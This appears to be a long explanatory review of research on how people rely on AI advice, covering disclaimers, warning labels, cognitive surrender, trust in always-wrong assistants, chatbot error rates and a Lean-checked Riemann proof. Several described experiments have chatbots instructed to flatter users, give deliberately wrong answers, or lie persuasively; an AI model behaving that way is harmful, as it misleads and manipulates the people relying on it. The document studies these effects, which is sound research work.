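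| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

(The figures for experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.)

In Vicente and Matute's study, the "20% wrong" group made clearly fewer errors than the group with no figure, but only in the second half of the AI phase. It did not differ reliably from the "80% correct" group at any point. These results support a weaker claim than Vicente and Matute's conclusion that it is better to stress the risk of error than the accuracy rate. The researchers also cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who found that people accepted less AI advice after reading either figure, with no difference between the two.

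The general warning is harder to assess. The same wording nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Averaged across both experiments, people followed the wrong advice about 24% of the time with the warning and 32% without it.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped in the third experiment once the AI was off, because warned people did about as well as people who had never had AI advice, while unwarned people did clearly worse than that never-advised group. But the difference between warned and unwarned people, which is the direct test of the warning, was not statistically significant.

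In the first experiment, people who saw warnings rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, and the warnings had no visible effect on errors where the AI was right. Every group made errors on at most 7% of the samples that the AI had labeled correctly. However, the task was so easy that someone who ignored the AI completely would still have classified almost every sample correctly, so the experiments could not reveal the main harm of blanket distrust.

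People also followed wrong advice when they knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed errors. A person can know roughly how often an AI is wrong without knowing which answers to reject. In the first experiment, the group that read no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, when the true rate was 17%) but followed wrong advice most often.

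### A reminder on every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 Americans two logic questions from the law school admission test and two photographs of jars, and asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans each jar held. People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong. One group saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice, not just at the start, reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.

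The results for the logic questions count only cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 66% | 71% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.28 | −0.20 |

(The last two rows apply the standard formulas to the percentages.)

This is the most encouraging result for a disclaimer. People followed less wrong advice and, if anything, slightly more correct advice, so the disclaimer mostly improved their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. A disclaimer that did this would help whether the AI was usually right or usually wrong. People's confidence also rose less when they switched to a wrong answer than when they switched to a correct one, a difference that did not appear without the disclaimer.

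I would not put much weight on the disclaimer result yet. Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice, and the disclaimer improved this ratio with a p-value of 0.04. This was the only significant result among 12 such comparisons, which covered three designs and several ways of scoring the jars. One such result would not be surprising even if none of the designs worked. The disclaimer didn't reliably improve the ratio for the jars, and it didn't improve people's final scores on the logic questions. A later review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes the designs as generally failing to improve appropriate reliance.

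A classroom study offers some evidence that disclaimers help. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave university students a chatbot tutor for an assignment and put a disclaimer in some of its replies. They found that these disclaimers may reduce over-reliance when the tutor gives incorrect advice. However, this could also happen if students trusted all of the tutor's advice less, without getting better at spotting its errors.

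Both experiments were short, and people may stop noticing a message that appears on every answer, which safety researchers call alarm fatigue. Each person in the 400-person experiment saw the reminder only four times, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone would respond after seeing it under a thousand chatbot answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson suspect that such reminders work best for new or occasional users, and they suggest showing the reminders only when errors are especially likely.

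### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

Lawmakers in California and New York have proposed warning labels for companion chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels protect people from a chatbot's sycophancy. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

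One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. A stronger one warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this can harm people's relationships and well-being.

| Label | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
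|---|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | No clear change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus the harm | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

(Figures are differences from the unlabeled group, in standard deviations.)

The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small. Trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations, which means that about 57% of the people who saw the label trusted the chatbot less than the average person who saw no label. None of the labels had a clear effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship.

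The contrast in the paper's title is less certain than it sounds. The labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which counted as a real change, and people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much (0.08 or 0.09), which did not. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the data can't rule out a drop of that size in people's belief that they were right. The evidence on making amends is firmer for the strongest label, which probably raised people's willingness by less than 0.1, if at all.

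It is also hard to say what a successful label would do here. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and a label that made them doubt themselves would not have helped them. The researchers did not try to determine who was right, so they could not distinguish better judgment from general self-doubt.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons the labels had so little influence. People who saw a label felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't, and that feeling may be what makes flattery persuasive. Earlier research found that flattery from humans can work even when people recognize it as insincere. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them.

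### How do people read disclaimers?

A disclaimer could even backfire by making an AI system seem honest. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports that some people took AI disclaimers this way. One said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. This is plausible, since we often trust people more when they admit what they don't know. But the evidence is a few written comments in an exploratory study of 52 people, most of them highly educated, so we can't tell how common the reaction is.

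The study's ratings don't help much either. Participants read short passages of advice and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.26 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Since participants reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer to see, their ratings are probably not a reliable measure of what influenced them.

A much larger survey, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), asked a representative sample of 1,503 American adults in May 2025 what they want from these messages. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so most people learn nothing new from a notice containing only that warning. When participants marked helpful and unhelpful phrases in sample messages, they disliked vague statements that AI makes mistakes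 and preferred reminders to check the results. Many wanted to know how often AI is wrong, which subjects it is more reliable on, and exactly how to check it.

Kelley and colleagues therefore advise against repeating vague warnings. They may be right, but the survey measured what people like, and a warning can annoy people and still work. In the experiment with logic questions and jars, people rated the AI's advice as less helpful when it came with the disclaimer. Several of the survey's researchers work for Google, which sells AI products. They also recommend telling people that AI keeps improving, which participants liked to hear but which doesn't help anyone judge a particular answer.

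The survey also shows that some people use gut feeling to decide when to check AI results. About three-quarters of the 890 people who gave a usable answer said they check at least sometimes. Some 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know, but Kelley and colleagues point out that this can miss the errors that are hardest to notice.

### What would make a warning more useful?

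Showing the warning next to the advice may work better than showing it once beforehand. Peters and Scharlau suggest this as one reason their instruction failed. They cite Metzger and colleagues (2024), who found in an experiment that a disclaimer read before using a chatbot did not change people's attitudes to its answers. But timing can't be the whole explanation. The labels on the flattering chatbot stayed on screen throughout and had little influence, while a single message at the start reduced errors in two of the three medical experiments.

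**A stated error rate.** This gives people something to compare with their own ability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the person and the AI disagree. If the AI is right a share r of the time, the person alone is right a share q of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

$$\text{odds that the AI is right} = \frac{r\,(1-q)}{(1-r)\,q}$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who judges tissue samples correctly 96% of the time should usually overrule it, because they will be right in about 86% of their disagreements. Someone who is right only 60% of the time should usually follow it, because the AI will be right in about 73% of their disagreements. The same "20% wrong" label should therefore make experts rely more on their own judgment and beginners more willing to take the AI's advice. People also need to know their own accuracy, which many misjudge.

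The figure also has to be accurate. According to Vicente and Matute, an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) found that people were less likely to trust a fair AI model when it came with a warning about bias. A warning written for an older, less accurate chatbot could do similar harm if nobody updates it.

An overall error rate doesn't help people decide which answers to check. The AI in the medical experiments made all of its mistakes on samples in which the two colors were nearly balanced, so the most useful warning would have been to take extra care with those samples. People could then have accepted the other labels. The experiments did not test such a warning.

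A warning can change what people do even when it gives no instructions. In *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) found in an experiment with 252 school students that they asked for more hints after a warning that the tutor might make mistakes. The program behaved the same with and without the warning. But asking for a hint is not the same as catching an error, especially if the hint comes from the program that might be wrong.

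"Verify this" is better advice when people have a way to do it. Bo, Wan and Anderson asked participants not to consult outside sources. Those who read the reminder could still check a logic answer by going back over the argument, since the question contained everything they needed, but they couldn't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar from a photograph. This may be why the reminder seemed to help with the logic questions and not with the jars, although the researchers suggest that the longer advice about the jars also played a part. Most questions people ask chatbots can't be checked using only what's on the screen, so a useful reminder would also have to say where to look.

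## Do people trust AI answers too much or too little?

People do both, but in most experiments they trust AI answers too much. People who ask a chatbot a question usually accept its answer, and they accept wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. Distrust makes people reject correct answers as well as wrong ones, so whether more of it would help depends on how often chatbots are right, which varies a lot by subject.

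### What is cognitive surrender?

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the clearest evidence of over-reliance, from three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle answers. The experiments used seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem. Most participants could ask ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for help in a chat window next to the puzzle. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It added a short explanation either way.

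In the first experiment, 359 people took part, and those with a chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who opened the chat followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Standard signal detection formulas give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.62 and a bias (c) of −1.14, so people were somewhat able to tell correct answers from wrong ones but leaned heavily toward accepting both. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

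Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem.

The experiments can't show how often people stopped thinking. When people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they used it 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who already thinks the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, and then gets the same answer from the chatbot, may have thought as much as they would have alone. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large.

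Gut feeling would have been a poor defense here because the wrong answers were the intuitive ones. A person who rejected whatever felt odd would have accepted many of the chatbot's errors and doubted some of its correct answers.

It is also easy to miss that people with the chatbot did slightly better overall. If it is right a share p of the time, and people use it as they did in the experiment, it helps them when

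$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1-p) > 45.8, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.36$$

With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time, they would have solved about 67%. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

### Money and feedback made people more selective

In the third experiment, 450 people solved the puzzles online. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right.

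| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chatbot answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong chatbot answers followed | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.00 | −0.81 |

(The last two rows apply the standard formulas to the percentages, which cover only puzzles where people opened the chat.)

This looks very different from blanket distrust. People rejected more than twice as many wrong answers while accepting slightly more of the correct ones.

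We can't tell whether the bonus or the feedback caused the gain, because the same people got both. Part of the gain probably came from people trying harder. On a puzzle where nobody had a chatbot, the bonus and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64%, and people who can solve a puzzle are better able to notice a wrong answer. Even with the bonus and feedback, people followed more than half of the chatbot's errors.

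Time pressure made people less accurate, but it did not make their accuracy depend more on whether the chatbot was right. In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Working alone, they solved 33% of the puzzles, compared with 47% for people with no time limit. Those with the 30-second limit who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong. The gap was almost the same without a time limit (80% and 20%).

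### An assistant that was always wrong

Chatbot users rarely get the kind of feedback Shaw and Nave provided. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without it. Participants answered 30 tricky two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

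| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation? | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

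Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The last row is the most worrying because nearly half of the people who had been about 95% sure of a correct answer gave it up on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. They did this even though the instructions had told them that the advisor "may not always be correct".

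Feedback helped a lot, but not completely. People who knew that the assistant had been wrong every time rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still accepted its answer to a question they were unsure about.

In a fourth experiment, some people had a human advisor instead of an AI. The AI persuaded people in 83% of all conversations, while human advisors did so in 65%. The AI was just as persuasive in the first conversation, so people did not need time to build trust in it.

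These results may exaggerate how easily a chatbot's mistakes change people's minds. The assistants were set up to persuade, whereas ordinary chatbot errors are accidental, and the participants in the first three experiments were psychology students with no money at stake. But there is no obvious reason why people would learn any faster from accidental errors that nobody points out.

### The best evidence for trusting yourself

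The same experiments also provide the best evidence that people should sometimes trust their own judgment. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, AI assistants changed people's minds 82% of the time when arguing for the truth and 60% of the time when arguing for a falsehood, which gives a d′ of about 0.66.

The assistant corrected people who were wrong more often than it misled people who were right, but the gap depended on how confident people were in their first answer. In Jones and colleagues' statistical model, the gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. It grew because confidence made people who were right much harder to mislead (the assistant's success rate fell from 82% to 60%) but made people who were wrong only slightly harder to correct (83% to 77%). So a strong feeling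 of "I know this" did carry some information.

This does not mean that people should stick to their answer whenever they feel sure. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. If someone who is right 55% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the AI has about an 88% chance of being right, according to the formula for disagreements in the previous section. The questions were unusually tricky, and people can expect to do better on subjects they know well.

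The advantage also appeared only when people could argue with the assistant. Some participants in the third experiment only read a hint claiming that one answer was correct. When they got no feedback, false hints changed 32% of minds and true ones 25%, so their first impression of the claim did not help. A discussion offers more chances to expose a false claim. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles every day for ten days, and people must work out when it was half its final size. The answer is day 9. An assistant told to defend day 5 gave up its position in 54% of conversations.

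Concessions by the assistants account for a small part of the result. The assistants conceded in 8% of conversations where they defended a falsehood, and in only one of 1,467 where they defended the truth. Excluding those conversations made the overall advantage of the truth borderline, but the advantage was still linked to confidence.

People who got no feedback resisted many of the assistant's false claims but trusted it just as much on the next question, so someone who relies on gut feeling may catch one error and still accept the next. Perhaps they felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to decide that the assistant was unreliable. In one experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but this difference did not affect whether they followed it.

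### What makes people check an answer?

In the experiments so far, people had to judge an answer by themselves. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) let 199 people check anything they liked. Each person answered six difficult factual questions, with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a web search button below it. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer is a tigress, and the wrong answer was the mosquito, which spreads disease but does not eat people. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

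Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two people visited at least one website that was not an AI tool on every one of the six questions, and 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, while those who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were more likely to. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something people already had before the study, but they measured it after the questions, so catching a few errors could also have lowered it.

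When asked how they decided whether to check an answer, many people said they checked when it sounded wrong. But whether the chatbot's answer was actually wrong made no detectable difference to whether they opened another website, so for these answers, at least, the feeling that something was off did not help people find the errors. Part of the reason may be that the wrong answers were chosen to be plausible, and that only 54 people checked some questions and not others.

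Doubting the chatbot's ability worked much like blanket distrust. For each standard deviation that people rated a question as harder for the chatbot, their odds of accepting a correct answer were about 79% lower, and their odds of accepting a wrong one about 85% lower. The net effect on accuracy was slightly negative, even though half of the answers were wrong. (People gave these ratings after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had just found conflicting sources.)

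A friendly tone had the opposite effect. When the chatbot used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", people had about twice the odds of agreeing with its wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues emphasize this result, but the effect on correct answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. The friendly tone seems to have made people more likely to accept answers whether they were right or wrong, and only seven people mentioned it when explaining their decisions.

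Checking did not always help. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which websites disagree. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but not on the particular questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. These people may simply be better at finding information.

Familiarity with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token" seemed more useful. People who said they knew more of these terms did not check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right. Since they rated their own knowledge and nobody taught them the terms, this doesn't show that learning them would help.

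Asking an AI to check claims may make people worse at checking them on their own over time. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons) describes an MIT Media Lab study in which 67 people judged news headlines with pictures over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study, though about a quarter of them thought they were improving. The article mentions no comparison group that worked without a chatbot, so the drop may have happened because later items were harder or people lost interest. It is still large enough to be worth testing more carefully.

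### Do people ever trust AI too little?

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they would do better to keep using it. A few years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. Both happen, and whether people see the algorithm's errors seems to matter a lot. In most of the experiments where people over-relied on chatbots, nobody told them which answers were wrong.

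Jones and colleagues found a pattern that resembles aversion in the experiment with human advisors, where everyone got feedback. People reacted much more strongly to an AI's errors than to a person's. An AI that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded people 90% of the time in the fifth, while one that had been right in only half of them persuaded people 55% of the time. For human advisors with the same records, the rates were 51% and 45%. But on two-choice questions, an advisor who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so losing trust in the AI was reasonable. The drop in trust would be aversion only if people also abandoned an AI that was usually right.

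Some people seem to start from distrust. One participant in Yazan and colleagues' experiment wrote that the chatbots were "mostly wrong", although everyone had received three right answers and three wrong ones.

People can also doubt true information because they trust AI. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people fact-checks of political headlines by an early version of ChatGPT. It identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not reliably help people tell true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labeled a true headline as false, people believed that headline less than they would have without the fact-check.

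Surveys of trust in AI measure what people say, so they can make people seem too skeptical. Yazan and colleagues' participants rated their trust in chatbots at 3.43 out of 7 on average, slightly below the midpoint, yet more than half of them used chatbots every day. Most people in the American survey by Kelley and colleagues also knew that generative AI makes mistakes. We can't tell from either result whether people reject good answers. Jones and colleagues' participants followed the always-wrong assistant even though they rated its reliability low.

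Under-reliance may still cause many mistakes, because chatbots usually give people far more chances to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chat rejected only 7.3% of correct answers and accepted 79.8% of wrong ones, which looks like a problem of too much trust. The two kinds of mistake become equally common when

$$0.073\,p = 0.798\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.92$$

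If a chatbot is right more than about 92% of the time, even people this trusting will reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones.

### How often are chatbots wrong now?

Whether people trust AI answers too much or too little depends on what they ask. Randall (September 2026) reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. This doesn't show that chatbots are wrong this often about everything. Tests like this often use harder questions than people normally ask, and their results depend on how strictly researchers mark partly correct answers.

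*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a trial that Bean and colleagues published in 2026, with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Working alone, the AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were already old when the trial was published, and current ones probably do better.

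These figures can go into the break-even formula. For the invented warning used earlier, the break-even point was 57%. For the ChatGPT lesson in the Estonian experiment, where students rejected 17.7 percentage points more correct answers and accepted 7.2 points fewer wrong ones, it is much lower:

$$p = \frac{0.072}{0.177 + 0.072} \approx 0.29$$

The table shows how each would change the number of mistakes per 100 answers.

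| Task | Answers that are correct | Invented warning | Estonian lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering financial questions | 43% | 5.0 fewer | 3.5 more |
| Choosing the next step in a medical case | 56.3% | 0.3 fewer | 6.8 more |
| Identifying a relevant condition | 94.9% | 13.2 more | 16.4 more |

A general warning might help with financial questions, make almost no difference to choosing the next medical step, and do harm when people want to know what their symptoms could mean. The Estonian figures are uncertain because only 36 students took part, but if they are roughly right, that kind of distrust would not help overall even with financial questions. These conclusions treat all mistakes as equally bad, but a warning could still be worthwhile when the illness is serious and accepting a wrong answer would be far worse than rejecting a correct one.

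When members of the public used the models behind the health figures, they identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. The review attributes this more to the interaction between people and models than to the models' own errors. For example, a person who leaves out an important symptom may get a worse answer than the model would give to a full description. The p in the formula should therefore be the share of correct answers that people receive, which may be well below a model's test score. A lower p would make a warning more useful than the last row suggests, although a better description of the symptoms would help more than a warning.

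Recent tests of chatbots on news have had mixed results. In August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims, even after Full Fact's staff had written about them. In the same month, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia in a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Both tests concentrated on false claims, so neither gives an error rate for ordinary questions about the news. The title of Full Fact's first report on its chatbot benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that results can also change quickly.

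In the NPR test, chatbots were better at not repeating the false stories than search engines or the AI summaries that appear above search results. Another problem with general distrust, then, is that someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about such a story and searches the web instead may get a less accurate answer.

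## Can intuition judge claims about what AI can do?

Intuition is a poor guide to what AI can do. People seem to judge an AI system's abilities much as they would judge a person's, but AI systems can fail where a person would succeed, and they change faster than people's impressions of them. Habitual disbelief is no better. In November 2026, it would have led people to reject a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It would have served them better with some claims Anthropic made two months earlier about a discovery in biology.

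### What popular skeptics advise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024) for general readers. "Snake oil" is their term for AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. Their main advice is to stop treating AI as one thing. They imagine a language whose only word for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft is "vehicle", so people argue about whether vehicles are efficient without noticing that they mean different machines.

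Narayanan and Kapoor consider generative AI, such as chatbots, a real advance that companies often oversell. They are much more critical of predictive AI, which organizations use to forecast who will commit a crime or do well in a job. One of their examples is a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using thousands of details about each family. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs. This argument should remain fairly strong as AI improves, because much of a child's future depends on events that nobody has recorded, and a better model can't make up for the missing information.

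Narayanan and Kapoor's book is titled *AI Snake Oil: What Artificial Intelligence Can Do, What It Can't, and How to Tell the Difference*. They therefore treat judging AI as a skill that ordinary people lack but can learn.

Bender and Hanna put more weight on people's right to object. They want readers to ask how a company evaluated its system, whether it describes the system as if it were human, and who gains or suffers from the system's use. They are right that a worker doesn't need to understand neural networks to object when software decides their hours. But whether the AI works is a separate question, and people's dislike of how a company uses it can easily influence their answer.

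### Why one success or failure misleads

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalize from one AI answer to the next. The researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, with questions from 79 tasks.

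For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To find out when they did, the researchers trained a small language model to predict the changes. It predicted, for example, that people who saw a wrong answer about chemistry would revise their expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a TV sitcom would not affect their expectations about arithmetic. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

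These would be reasonable ways to judge a person. Someone who can do college physics can almost certainly do elementary math. But Llama 2, a language model from Meta, answered an economics question correctly and then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one puzzle and failed on a nearly identical one.

A more capable model can therefore cause more mistakes. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might correctly limit the weaker model to arithmetic and make no mistakes, but trust the stronger model with all three subjects and get every problem in single-variable calculus wrong.

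To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight of them. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score before rescaling is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

A larger α gives more weight to doubting the model when it is wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model). With α set for someone who would use a model only if they were 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca). The researchers conclude that large models can create false confidence.

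The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is too small to rank the two models with much confidence. At that setting, the score is close to the average doubt people have about questions the model gets wrong. So people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it got wrong, which suggests that they had little idea where either would fail.

These beliefs are also estimates from the small language model, not the views of people who had used GPT-4. Each person saw only one answer before revising, whereas regular users see hundreds. Nobody in the study judged a human, so the researchers' comparison with judging a person is an untested analogy.

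People may draw broad conclusions about chatbots' abilities because chatbots will attempt almost anything. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that this versatility can create an "illusion of universal competence". People make the opposite mistake when they see a chatbot fail at something easy and assume that it can't do anything hard.

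### Impressions go out of date

Llama 2 came out in July 2023. Someone who watched it fail at arithmetic and concluded that language models can't do math had some evidence, but by late 2026 that conclusion was badly wrong. If wrong answers affect people more than right ones, an early failure may leave a stronger impression than later successes. Vafa and colleagues did not test how long such impressions last, and they note that the way people generalize may change as they learn more about AI.

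Even professional forecasters have been far off. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that forecasters had expected the best AI score on a set of competition math problems to reach about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50%. They were also slightly too optimistic about how well image-recognition systems would resist deliberately misleading pictures, so telling them to expect faster progress in general would not have been enough.

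Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train them. Hinton knew a lot about image recognition, but whether his prediction came true also depended on what radiologists do and how hospitals work.

### A proof that sounded too good to be true

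The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, "Claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year ..." On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude.

There were other reasons to be suspicious. Alpöge released no paper, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Anthropic had listed on the stock market the day before. Outsiders questioned both the proof and its timing, and prediction markets were split, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alpöge admitted that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive.

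What Alpöge did release was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Volunteers had checked four things:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so the code was about the right problem.
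- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, some by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published these four tests eight days before the announcement, so nobody could say that the volunteers had made up easy tests for this proof.

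A low base rate is a good reason to doubt such an announcement but not a reason to go on doubting it after the checks. Suppose one claimed proof in 1,000 is correct, a correct proof always passes, and a wrong one slips through one time in a million. The odds that a proof is correct after it passes are

$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{1}{0.000001} \approx 1{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

These figures are invented, but they show how a strong check can outweigh a long record of failures. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives should count for much less, because a company has as much reason to publicize a correct proof as a wrong one. Huxiu reports that Claude had written part of one of the checkers, which was a better reason for concern. But Lean's official checker and several independent ones reached the same result.

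At about the same time, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Someone who dismisses every claimed proof, or believes every one, would have treated the two the same way.

The scientist Yates (2026) responded better on the first day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calling the announcement "huge news, if true" and explaining that Lean is a much stricter test than asking another chatbot whether a proof looks convincing. Readers who withheld judgment waited only a day for the answer.

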